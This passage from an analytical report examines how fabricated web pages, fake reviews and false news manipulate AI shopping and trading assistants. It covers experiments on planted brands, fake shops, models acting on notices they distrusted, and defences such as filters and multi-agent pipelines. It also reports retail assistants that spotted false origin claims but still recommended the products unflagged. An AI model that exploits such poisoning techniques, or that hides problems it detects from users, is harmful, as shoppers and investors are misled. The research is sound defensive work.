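Even Gemini and Perplexity repeated false claims in fewer than half of their answers, which doesn't support Makosiewicz's conclusion that AI chose detailed fiction over vague truth almost every time. The scoring is also odd, because the official page was as fictional as the other accounts. Claude, which Makosiewicz criticises for ignoring that page, therefore gave the most accurate answer available. Every question already named the company, so the test didn't measure recommendations, and it's better evidence about how assistants handle rumours than about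 how they advise shoppers. The article ends by advising companies to monitor their brands, and Ahrefs sells software for that.

In early 2026, Thomas Germain of the BBC tested AI assistants by publishing a blog post about an invented hot-dog championship for technology journalists, in which he placed himself near the top. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the invented facts within a day, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). His post had no competition from honest pages, because nobody else had any reason to write about the hot-dog skills of technology journalists.

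### The deodorant with one good answer

A test by the marketer Deana Burke is more relevant to shopping. Burke invented a natural deodorant called Morrowen and, on 2 July 2026, bought it a web address for $11.25. Its only web presence was a three-page site and one article on the newsletter platform Substack. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) quotes Burke, from the business magazine Inc., on how little went into it: "I didn’t spam Reddit, I didn’t do a bunch of fake UGC videos."

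After about three weeks, ChatGPT began to recommend Morrowen. Burke tested ChatGPT with web search on two narrow questions about skin irritation from deodorant ingredients, and it put Morrowen first in all four answers. One answer placed it directly above a real, clinically tested brand.

The fake succeeded only on those two questions. It-daily's *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports that Morrowen never appeared when Burke asked 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant was best, or when ChatGPT's web search was off. Claude and Gemini never named it. MediaPost's short summary says that other models also recommended it, but the more detailed accounts contradict this.

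Four answers are a small sample. Even if they were independent, a fake that ChatGPT recommended only 40% of the time could appear in all four. Dataiads, a company that sells product-data services to retailers, points out that all the successes came from one assistant and may have depended on Burke's account history. Still, the result with web search switched off suggests that ChatGPT found Morrowen by searching and hadn't learned about it in training.

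In Burke's view, ChatGPT repeated the website's text about the deodorant as if it were independent advice, but didn't invent any claims. Luo and Chen found that the models they tested often did worse, adding praise that appeared nowhere in the pages.

### Fractl's simulated search results

Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) was a laboratory experiment, though the press often mentions it alongside these field tests. Fractl, a marketing agency, gave nine models six made-up search results, each about a different company, and put nothing on the web. Five of the companies were real competitors, and the sixth was either another real company or one that Fractl had just invented. Each model answered 672 times, as Fractl varied the wording, the order of the results and the strength of the praise.

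When the instructions simply invited the models to use the results, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and gpt-oss recommended the invented company 94% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 56% to 65% of the time, and Claude Fable 5, the newest model, did so 31% of the time. When Fable 5 left out the company, it warned the user about the company.

These rates are much higher than the 42.7% in Luo and Chen's main test, probably because the two tests asked different questions. Fractl let the models name up to eight companies and showed them only six, so a model could name them all without having to choose. Luo and Chen asked for five products and supplied ten pages, many of which mentioned several brands. The real companies in Fractl's test appeared in 85% to 100% of answers, which suggests that the six models with the highest rates were mostly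 copying the list.

The improvement in Fable 5 looks more meaningful. With most of the models, a glowing review moved a real company from last place in the results to a higher place in the answer. Fable 5 kept the company in last place, and one of its answers included a caution that the praise came from a single source. That would be a sensible response to a site like Morrowen's, but it might not help against a network that publishes the same claim through 188 accounts.

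Fractl also told the models to recommend only companies they were confident existed. Eight of the nine then recommended the invented company in at most 4% of answers, although some also recommended small real companies less often. Fractl sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. It discloses this interest and has published its data.

### Shops that take the money

A fake shop can do more harm than an invented deodorant that nobody can buy, because it can take a customer's money and card details. In June 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had directed people to copies of well-known retailers' websites. Android Authority attributes the findings to Ask Silver, a scam-detection service.

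One of the copied retailers was Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag company that went into administration in January 2026. The clothing chain Next absorbed it, and its official website disappeared. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent sites when asked for the brand's popular bags. Customers were still searching for the brand, and the copies no longer had to compete with an official site.

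Nobody has shown how the copied shops got into the answers. TechSpot notes that Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian the model "may" have been poisoned, but the cause could be simpler. A copied shop has the right brand name, products and pictures, so an ordinary search engine might rank it well even if its makers did nothing special to influence AI.

Podqi, a company that helps brands fight counterfeits, tried to measure how common such referrals are. In September 2026, it and Gauge, which analyses AI search, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Birkenstock and Lululemon. They asked where to buy each brand online, whether it shipped abroad and whether it had regional websites. Each assistant gave 2,265 answers, or 15 per brand.

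About 9% of the 6,795 answers mentioned at least one site that Podqi considered risky, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning.

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that mentioned a risky site, which would be about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings overall. Perplexity and Gemini together would then have warned users in only about 3% of such answers.

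Of the 718 web addresses Podqi flagged as risky, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive. Shoppers can't be defrauded through an inactive address today, although a criminal might register it later. Since 57% of 9% is about 5%, at most one answer in 20 recommended a suspected fake shop, and the true share is probably lower. Podqi also profits from worry about counterfeits and wrote the questions itself, so its rates may not match those in everyday use.

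Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional websites and international delivery. In some cases, the assistant presented an unofficial site as a brand's shop for a country where the brand had none. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that risky sites came up about half as often for big brands as for smaller ones. Many of these mistakes may involve no deliberate manipulation of AI. For instance, an old page could still list a web address that the brand has given up.

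The security company Netcraft found a lower rate of harmful links when it asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retailers. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives the rate of malicious links as 1.7% across 2,905 answers. Even this rate matters, because a fake bank login page can cost the user much more than a pair of counterfeit sandals. Like Podqi, Netcraft sells protection against the problem it measured.

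### Why obscure questions are easier to influence

In the laboratory, Luo and Chen's models recommended fakes in every product category, while in the field Morrowen appeared every time for two questions and never for 13 others. The results differ because Luo and Chen put the false pages in front of the models, whereas Burke's page first had to turn up in a search. A new three-page website has almost no chance of turning up for a question about the best deodorant, because thousands of established pages compete for the same few places. But hardly anybody has written about irritation from two particular ingredients, so a page on exactly that subject can rise to the top of the results, where it has the most influence.

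Popular questions also tend to bring up the same well-known brands, which may be why Luo and Chen's models recommended fewer fake phones than fake restaurants. Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search* describes a study by the firm geoSurge, in which models searched by name for 55.7% of the brands they knew best but only 17.4% of the others. An assistant asked about a popular product may therefore search for the brands it knows best, leaving less room for new ones.

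A small change in wording can remove this protection. Fractl asked Claude Haiku eight times for companies that offer note-taking software, and the model named Notion every time. When Fractl asked about enterprise content services, Haiku never named Notion. A model's firm favourites for a common phrase may disappear when a user describes much the same thing in an unusual way.

*GEOHunter* complicates this explanation. Its clients appeared in at least 79% of answers for five kinds of product or service, including exam preparation and home storage devices, and in at most 17% for four others, including cat food and air conditioners. If well-known brands crowded out the rest, clients should have done worse in categories with a dominant leader. They did slightly better, at 54% against 47%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the questions were fairly general shopping questions and the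 clients were established businesses, so the test gives little evidence about how an unknown brand would do on a very narrow question.

Few people ask any one obscure question, so a successful fake may reach only a handful of buyers. But there are many such questions, and shoppers with an unusual problem often have nobody else to ask. In investing, the nearest equivalent is probably a question about a small company that few analysts or journalists follow. None of these field tests planted a false report about a real company's shares, which would have risked misleading investors.

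## Why plausible false sources are hard to detect

In the field tests, ChatGPT recommended a deodorant that existed only on a few web pages. Assistants would be much safer if they could recognise such pages as false. But if a false review and an honest one contain the same words, a model that sees only the text has to judge them the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. A more capable model or a person would have the same problem.

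Most fakes differ from honest texts at least slightly, and a detector can use the differences. When half of the texts are fake, the accuracy of the best possible detector depends on the total variation distance, the measure used earlier to compare a model's probabilities before and after a summary:

best possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + distance)

Here the distance compares how often each text appears among the real items and among the fakes. At a distance of 0, any text is as likely to be fake as real, and no detector can do better than random guessing. At 1, no text appears in both groups, so a perfect detector could exist. Forgers of reviews and news can keep the distance small in several ways.

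### Nothing to contradict

A model can reject a page that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome because the correct location appears thousands of times in its training data. That data includes nothing about a vacuum cleaner that went on sale last week or a resignation that a company announced this morning, so a false review of the vacuum or a false report of the resignation doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. The model also can't reliably identify false reports by how surprising they are, because real news is often surprising.

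Misleading context can change a model's answers even to questions it reliably gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had correctly named the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but changed its answer after reading that other AI agents agreed on somebody else.

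Models' answers stayed correct more often when the models had also learned related facts. In a further test by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3's accuracy on a fact fell by 17.6% when it had learned the related facts well and by 28.8% when it had learned them poorly. A model can't have learned any related facts about an invented deodorant. It may have learned a lot about deodorants in general, but that only helps it reject claims that couldn't be true of any deodorant.

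### Signs of credibility

Readers who can't check a claim often judge it by its presentation. Wang and Saxena tested how much presentation mattered to their trading agent, which changed most of its decisions after reading false news. They took five false items, paired each with one stock, and varied one feature of the wording at a time. One item reported the arrest of a company's chief executive, and the original version changed the agent's decision every time. It never changed the decision when they removed either the named source or the words that marked the report as urgent, although the claim was the same. Describing the news as unconfirmed cut the items' success by 60% to 80%. Their length made little difference.

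The fall from 100% to 0% comes from one item about one stock. The test covered only 175 decisions, five for each version of an item, and the agent's answers vary so little from run to run that five identical results are hardly more informative than one. Wang and Saxena also count a trading halt as a source detail, though it is arguably part of the news. The test is good evidence that a small detail can decide the outcome, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that happens.

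Honest journalists name their sources, so it is reasonable to give weight to a named source, but a forger can type the same name. A filter can't reject every urgent report with a named source, because genuine breaking news looks the same. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence based only on content can separate genuine reports from forged ones, and that a defence needs other information, such as who published the report.

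Web addresses are harder to copy than a writing style, and models can use them to judge a site's authority to some extent. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five small and mid-sized models to rank lists of websites by authority, then compared the results with PageRank, a score that rises when other important pages link to a site. Using only the addresses, the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the PageRank order, where 1 would be a perfect match.

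Showing the models text from the sites often made their judgements worse. When they scored whole lists, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.67 to 0.29 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models treated fluent writing as a sign of authority, though ten extracts in one prompt may also have overloaded small models. But text did help when two sites had nearly the same PageRank.

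PageRank measures prominence, not accuracy. It also applies to a whole site, so a high score for a forum or blog platform gives no information about whoever wrote a particular post there. *GEOHunter* traced a promotional network that published on such platforms.

### Three reviews by one author

Agreement between sources is often the best evidence a shopper has, but its value depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 25% chance that a new vacuum cleaner is good, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that customers are three times as likely to praise a good vacuum as a bad one. Each independent favourable review then triples the odds, so three of them multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

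If one customer wrote all three reviews, only the first adds evidence. It multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the chance to 50%. If the seller wrote them, they provide no evidence, because the seller would have praised the vacuum in any case, and the chance stays at 25%.

The shopper usually doesn't know who wrote the reviews, and even a mild suspicion matters a lot. Suppose customers praise a good vacuum 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the seller wrote all three reviews. The chance of seeing three favourable reviews is then:

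- for a good vacuum, 0.9 × 0.6³ + 0.1 = 0.294
- for a bad vacuum, 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 = 0.107

The reviews now multiply the odds by 2.7 instead of 27. Adding more favourable reviews weakens the evidence further. Ten favourable reviews out of ten would raise the odds by just 5%, because ten real customers would rarely all be pleased, so it's more likely that the seller wrote them.

Language models don't seem to weigh agreement in this way. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, products and places. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

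source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

The researchers showed the models each pair of tables in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the first table would cancel out. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

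Repetition was enough to overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media accounts and varied how the accounts' version appeared:

| Social media version | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, table shown twice | 33.9 points |
| One account, table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, table shown once | 6.2 points |

In both cases where the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version. When it appeared once with two accounts named above it, they kept the government's version. Repeating the text therefore affected the models far more than naming a second account, which is roughly the opposite of the advice in the vacuum example. This also benefits a network that copies one article to several platforms.

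These tests used bare tables, forced a choice and allowed no reasoning, and newer commercial models might do better. A publisher's name had no effect on Lu and Zhang's forecasting systems, for example, perhaps because full articles gave them so much other information. But the models in *Whose Facts Win?* also tended to pick an answer when there was no basis for one. When Schuster and colleagues named no sources and added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3%, though it was clearly the right choice.

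Larger models don't reliably detect false agreement either. In a test on five stocks, Wang and Saxena used one item that imitated several agreeing sources. It changed none of GPT-4o's decisions but 40% of GPT-5's.

### People and models judging reviews

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models can tell real product reviews from fake ones. The test used 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 fake reviews that ChatGPT o1 wrote in the style of ordinary customers. A group of 288 UK adults judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real or fake. Seven models then did the same task three times each.

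| Judge | Real reviews called real | Fakes called fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 36% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

When asked to tell real reviews from fake ones, people were right 50.8% of the time and the models between about 35% and 50%, so none did meaningfully better than guessing. ChatGPT o1 recognised only one fake in 75 attempts, even though it had written them. People's confidence averaged about 67%, and the more confident people were no more accurate than the rest. Familiarity with language models didn't help, although younger people did slightly better.

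People and models relied on different clues to spot fake reviews. People distrusted glowing reviews, so they caught more five-star fakes but also rejected more honest five-star reviews. This distrust leaves them exposed to fake negative reviews, which a seller might post about a competitor. Models tended to believe long reviews.

Both habits backfired on this set. The real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the fakes 3.9, so people's suspicion of high ratings misled them. The fakes were also longer, averaging 66 words to the real reviews' 36, which misled the models that trusted length. With only 50 reviews, these differences could easily be due to chance, and another set might have produced better scores. Zhai and Ching found that the fakes sellers buy on Amazon are typically more positive than honest reviews, so people's suspicion might work better on those.

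The experiment also tested for machine writing, which isn't quite the same as dishonesty. Nobody checked whether the 25 "real" Amazon reviews came from honest customers. If about one in eight was fake, as Alma Economics' estimate suggests, roughly three of them were fake. The models date from early 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### A credible text and a true one

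A similar confusion can arise when a model generates the test material. To study misinformation, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had four models write misleading stories about recent events in areas such as health and finance. GPT-4o-mini kept the 8,201 of 10,794 stories that it rated credible and worth sharing.

When two people checked 150 of the accepted stories, they classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. The process had selected for stories that sounded credible, and the easiest way to write one is apparently to make claims that are true or impossible to check.

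On a seven-point scale, three models rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than the generated stories. Without the check, this small gap would look like a failure to detect lies. The gap was wider, at 2.1 to 2.4 points, between credible news and 490 claims that professional fact-checkers had found false.

The larger gap doesn't prove that the models can detect lies either. The claims that fact-checkers choose may be unusually far-fetched, and the two collections differ in style and origin. Kanaan and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as a measure of how well models separate two groups of texts. A low rating means that a text looks doubtful to the model, which can also happen with a true report.

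### News paragraphs with altered facts

A benchmark of financial news avoids this problem because the changes to each paragraph are known. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2025 news about American stocks and had GPT-4.1 write a false version of each paragraph. Each false version reversed the direction of the news, changed a number, exaggerated the tone or gave a different cause for an event. Financial experts checked the rewrites, which left 1,826 pairs of original and false paragraphs.

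When 14 models saw one paragraph at a time and had to say whether it was true, they scored between 45% and 54%. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 scored about 45% and 46%, so they were slightly more likely to reject a real paragraph than an altered one. Giving the models a few solved examples helped a little, raising the best score to 58%.

The mistakes suggest what the models based their judgments on. They tended to reject real forecasts, such as one that Tesla's earnings would fall by nearly 30%, because nobody had confirmed them yet. They accepted a story about McDonald's with invented figures because it read like a Reuters report. Some models also treated events from 2025 as future events.

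The same models did far better when Jiang and colleagues showed them the original next to the altered version. Most scored between 85% and 98%, and GPT-5 Mini went from the lowest score on single paragraphs to the highest on pairs. However, the models were told which version was the original and only had to name the type of change. The result shows that they could read the text well enough to spot a difference, but not that they could tell which of two conflicting reports was true, as an investor's assistant would have to do.

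### Does a score of 96.3% refute the argument?

The benchmark became a public competition. Hoang and Nguyen (2026) won it with the system described in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, which scored 96.3% on a test set whose answers the organisers had withheld. Two other teams also scored over 95%. GPT-4.1 scored 57% when given two solved examples.

The winning system was a Qwen2.5 model that Hoang and Nguyen had fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled paragraphs from the benchmark. In Hoang and Nguyen's own tests, six sizes of the model scored between 49% and 56% before this training. Afterwards, all six scored at least 94% on paragraphs presented without examples.

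One of Hoang and Nguyen's own examples makes this score hard to take at face value. In the original paragraph, Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% since the last earnings report, and in the altered version they had risen 0.6%. Nobody could tell which figure is right without looking up the share price. Yet by the formula at the start of this section, the real and altered paragraphs in the test set must have been at least 0.93 apart, which appears to refute the claim that a single paragraph contains too little information to show whether it is false.

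Changed numbers account for 703 of the benchmark's 1,826 pairs. If they left no trace, a detector would get about half of those pairs right by chance, and its overall accuracy would be about 81% even if it got all the others right. Assuming the test set had a similar mix, the winning system's score implies that the paragraphs with changed numbers also contained some detectable signal.

The rewriter's style may have revealed which paragraphs were false. GPT-4.1 wrote every false paragraph and none of the true ones, so a system could score well by learning to recognise small habits in GPT-4.1's rewriting, without judging any facts. After training, a model with half a billion parameters did as well as one 64 times larger, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the task required very little financial knowledge. Jiang and colleagues checked whether simple features such as length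 and punctuation revealed the answers, but only for the task with paired paragraphs.

Memory may also explain the system's remaining misses, which were concentrated on stories for which it had seen neither version during training. It had presumably seen at least one version of the other stories, and a model that has already read the true Hilton paragraph can spot the false one by comparison. Hoang and Nguyen reject the idea that their system relies too much on memory. They attribute the misses to the natural limit of the task, because an altered number leaves almost no clue in the language. Both explanations can be true.

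The score probably reflects regularities in how the benchmark's creators made the fakes, and perhaps some stories that appeared in both the training and test data, so it doesn't refute the argument. A fairer test would use false paragraphs by other authors about events missing from the training data. It would also include true paragraphs that GPT-4.1 had reworded without changing the facts, to check whether the system was detecting the rewriting rather than false claims.

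Such a detector could help catch a forger who uses the same model in the same way. But it would also wrongly flag honest writers who use that model to polish their work, and it might stop working if the forger changed tools.

### What a good detector would achieve

Even a detector that works well makes a large number of mistakes when most reviews are honest. Suppose 12% of 10,000 reviews are fake, which is within Alma Economics' estimated range. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and clears 95% of the real reviews:

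| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 1,080 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Real reviews | 440 | 8,360 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,520 | 8,480 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,520 flagged reviews, 71% are fake. The other 440 come from real customers. The detector also misses 120 fakes. If only 2% of the reviews were fake, the same detector would flag 670, and 27% of those would be fake.

Whether the detector is accurate enough depends on how it is used. An assistant that ignored every flagged review would cut the share of fakes it reads from 12% to 1.4% and lose only 5% of the honest reviews. Cheating would also become more expensive, because a seller would have to buy about 1,000 fakes to get 100 past the detector. But using a flag to accuse a reviewer or ban a shop would be much harder to defend, because nearly three in ten accusations would be wrong.

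The judges in Meng and colleagues' experiment fell far short of this standard. At people's average rates, 12.5% of the reviews they flagged would be fake, hardly better than picking at random. At the seven models' average rates, only about 7% would be fake, so flagged reviews would be less likely to be fake than the rest.

These figures apply to a given product only if the detector's mistakes are evenly spread, and they may not be. If one careful seller wrote all 120 of the missed fakes about a single product, that product's page could be full of them while the average across the site looked excellent.

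### Noticing a problem and failing to act

Detecting a false source protects the user only if the assistant acts on it. In the Christmas shopping test, models often bought a deal they had just called suspicious. Kanaan and colleagues measured this gap between suspicion and action more systematically. They wrote 196 false notices with requests for passwords, payments or changes of plan, each with a legitimate counterpart. Five models rated the credibility of a notice. A simulated user then asked them to carry out the notice's request, using tools for actions such as sending money or updating a calendar.

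The models often carried out requests from notices that they had rated 3 or lower out of 7:

| Model | Acted on notices it distrusted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% |

Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, even though it gave these notices an average credibility rating of just 1.7. The type of action seems to have influenced its response more than the credibility rating did. Across the models, adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average credibility rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

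In some of these cases, the models may simply have been following the user's instructions. When the user just forwarded a notice and asked the assistant to deal with it, the models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. They also completed far fewer legitimate requests, so they hadn't become better at telling legitimate requests from fake ones. The test didn't record whether a model warned the user while carrying out the request, and a warning would make some of these cases less serious.

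When the models weren't first asked to rate credibility, their rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average. A test that asks for this rating first will therefore make an assistant look safer than it is for users who never ask.

An assistant may also fail to mention a problem it can detect because of how a company has set it up. *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), a study from Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, examined Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. US rules allow a "Made in USA" label only if all or virtually all of the product is American. According to Digital Trends, both assistants could spot listings that made this claim but gave a different country of origin elsewhere on the page. They still recommended or displayed such products, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI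 shopping tools handle 'Made in USA' claims*.

Erie Meyer told The American Prospect (2026) that the assistants can spot this fraud "on command" and that hiding it was a choice. The first claim fits the findings, but the second is harder to establish, because an assistant may not compare two parts of a listing unless someone asks it to. Some evidence points to a decision by the company. Amazon's assistant answered questions about products made in China but blocked similar questions about products made in the USA, and neither retailer lets shoppers filter by country of origin.

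The most widely quoted evidence is weaker. Godoy (2026) reported that when the researchers asked Sparky why it didn't flag suspicious claims, its reply called this "a business calculation, not a legal justification". But a chatbot has no special knowledge of why Walmart's managers made a decision, and it will produce a plausible reason for almost anything if asked. Amazon responded that it shows the country of origin on product pages when it has the information, and that it is working to make this information easier to find.

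The mismatches were also unusually easy to detect, because both statements were on the same page. But a mismatch only shows that one of the statements is wrong, and it could be the country-of-origin field. Retailers could tell their assistants to point out such conflicts without being asked. That wouldn't help with a seller who lies consistently, or with a review of a new vacuum cleaner that nothing else on the page contradicts.

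## Tests of countermeasures

Tests of a defence should measure both how much false content it stops and how much good content it loses. An assistant that ignored every review would never be misled by a fake one, but it would be little help to shoppers. Wang and Saxena similarly recommend testing defences for trading agents by setting each to block the same share of genuine news, then comparing how many decisions false news still changes. Few tests so far report both numbers.

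### Four defences against fake products

Luo and Chen tried four defences in FORGE, again with the fake brand on the top three of ten pages:

- **Sceptical prompt.** An extra instruction asked the model to distrust unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out.
- **Known-brand filter.** Software deleted every recommended brand that the same model hadn't named when it answered without any pages.
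- **Agreement filter.** Software deleted every brand that appeared on fewer than four of the ten pages.
- **Re-ranking.** Before the model read the pages, software put editorial ones first, commercial ones next and user-generated ones last.

| Defence | Models | Effect on fakes | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | 12 | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points | Not reported |
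| Known-brand filter | 6 | Removed 95% | 68% |
| Agreement filter | 12 | Removed 90% | 63% |
| Re-ranking | 6 | Removed 17% | None |

If an answer listed four real products and one fake, the known-brand filter would almost certainly delete the fake, but on average it would also delete nearly three of the real products. Deleting 68% of all brands at random would remove 68% of the fakes, and the filter removes only 27 percentage points more. The agreement filter beats random deletion by the same margin.

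The known-brand filter rejects real recommendations partly because each model had named only five brands per product without seeing the pages. A longer list would presumably save more of them. But the filter would still reject genuine products that went on sale after the model's training, which defeats the purpose of searching the web.

The agreement filter's 90% depends on the number of polluted pages:

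| Pages that must name the brand | Fakes removed | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The fake brand appeared on exactly three pages, so the filter caught it only when it required at least four. A vendor could pass that stricter filter by getting the brand onto a fourth page, and the bicycle campaign in *GEOHunter* used 188 accounts. Even the loosest threshold removed about half of the real recommendations, because many real brands appeared on fewer than three pages.

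Re-ranking, which deletes no pages, lowered the fooled rate of all six open-weight models, from 50.4% to 42.1% on average. It stopped 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones. Some of the polluted pages were editorial or commercial, so moving those types of page up sometimes put a polluted page in first place, where it has the most influence.

Real vendors mostly publish on user-generated platforms, so re-ranking might work better against them than it did in the experiment. But most assistants in *GEOHunter* reached the network's articles through copies on news portals and similar sites, and re-ranking could move those copies up. The rule also depends on a hand-made list of 63 websites and treats every other site as commercial. Re-ranking loses no recommendations, but Luo and Chen didn't measure whether the remaining advice got worse. A forum thread by people who have used a vacuum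 cleaner for three years may be better evidence than a magazine's buying guide.

### Why the sceptical prompt backfired

The sceptical prompt raised the fooled rate of the commercial models by an average of 24 percentage points and lowered that of the open-weight models by three. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40% to 84%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 48% to 80%, GPT-5.4 from 21% to 51% and Gemini 3 Flash from 13% to 44%.

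The prompt raised the fooled rate most where models had been fooled least. The rate rose by 32 points for phones and computers but by only six for dining, where models already recommended most of the fakes. The prompt lowered the rate only for skincare.

Luo and Chen argue that a model normally recommends phones it knows and passes over an unfamiliar name without examining it much, but that the prompt makes the model examine the name and sometimes accept it. They give the same explanation for why reasoning made two small models easier to fool. Gemini 3 Flash left out the fake phone 87% of the time without the prompt and less often with it, which doesn't fit their other description, that the prompt amplifies whatever a model would do anyway.

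A simpler explanation may be that the fake brand could meet the prompt's own standard. The prompt allowed an unfamiliar brand if several independent sources supported it, and the fake brand was on three pages. Repeating the experiment with a single polluted page would help separate the two explanations, but neither explains why the rates for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by only two or three points.

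Fractl's test favours the simpler reason. Telling the models to recommend only companies they were confident existed worked on eight of the nine models, though it somewhat disadvantaged small real companies. That instruction relies on what the model already knows, which a seller can't easily change, whereas a seller can buy support from several pages.

### Larger models and teams of analysts

For a trading agent, the easiest countermeasure to try is a better model. Wang and Saxena tested five strong false items on five stocks with three OpenAI models:

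| Kind of false item | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim about investor mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Panel of technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The figures are the shares of decisions that changed. Two of the five items were reports of events, so the average counts that kind twice. GPT-4o could detect the fake indicators by comparing them with the real ones in its prompt, but it had nothing to compare a false report of an arrest with.

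Because GPT-5's average is no better than GPT-4o's, Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. That is fair, but halving the success rate of the most dangerous kind of item is still a real improvement if the result holds for more than five stocks.

They also tried dividing the work among several agents, all running on the same inputs. In the linear pipeline, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader. In the star pipeline, three analysts studied the company's finances, its price chart and the tone of the news, and an aggregator combined their views for the trader. In the debate pipeline, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, and the trader read the whole discussion. Each pipeline made 200 decisions with false items, covering eight stocks.

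| Arrangement | Decisions changed from the single agent's | Decisions changed from the pipeline's own |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Linear | 28.5% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |

The second column of figures is a fairer test because it compares each pipeline with how the same pipeline would have performed without the false item.

Debate didn't help because the analysts repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a consensus. In the star pipeline, the trader received a hedged summary and usually declined to act on it. The false story still appeared in at least one analyst's or reviewer's output in every run of all three pipelines, so a company that checked only what its analysts wrote would think the star pipeline had failed.

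An attack success rate of 9% is the best result for any defence in the study, but there is little evidence on whether the defence also blocks good trades. The star pipeline matched the single agent on all eight decisions without false news, but only one of those was a trade, and none involved a real shock. A pipeline that ignores a false report of a chief executive's arrest might also ignore a true one, since the two can read alike. To find out, researchers would need to replay days on which such news was real and count how many good trades the pipeline missed. The extra model calls also take time, which matters when the value of news fades within minutes.

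A cautious trading policy has the same drawback. False items changed 28% of the agent's decisions when it was set to trade conservatively, compared with 70% in the aggressive setting. The conservative agent never changed its decision on the three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but changed 70% of its decisions on the two it had planned to buy. It would presumably also miss more genuine opportunities among the first three.

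### Deleting opinions from analyst reports

Hu and Zhao tried to make models less dependent on analysts by removing opinions from the reports. Their filter deleted every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in the MPQA lexicon, a standard dictionary of subjective language. The models then rated the shares based on the remaining text.

| Model | Accuracy without the analyst's rating | Accuracy without opinions |
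|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 26.7% | 33.1% |

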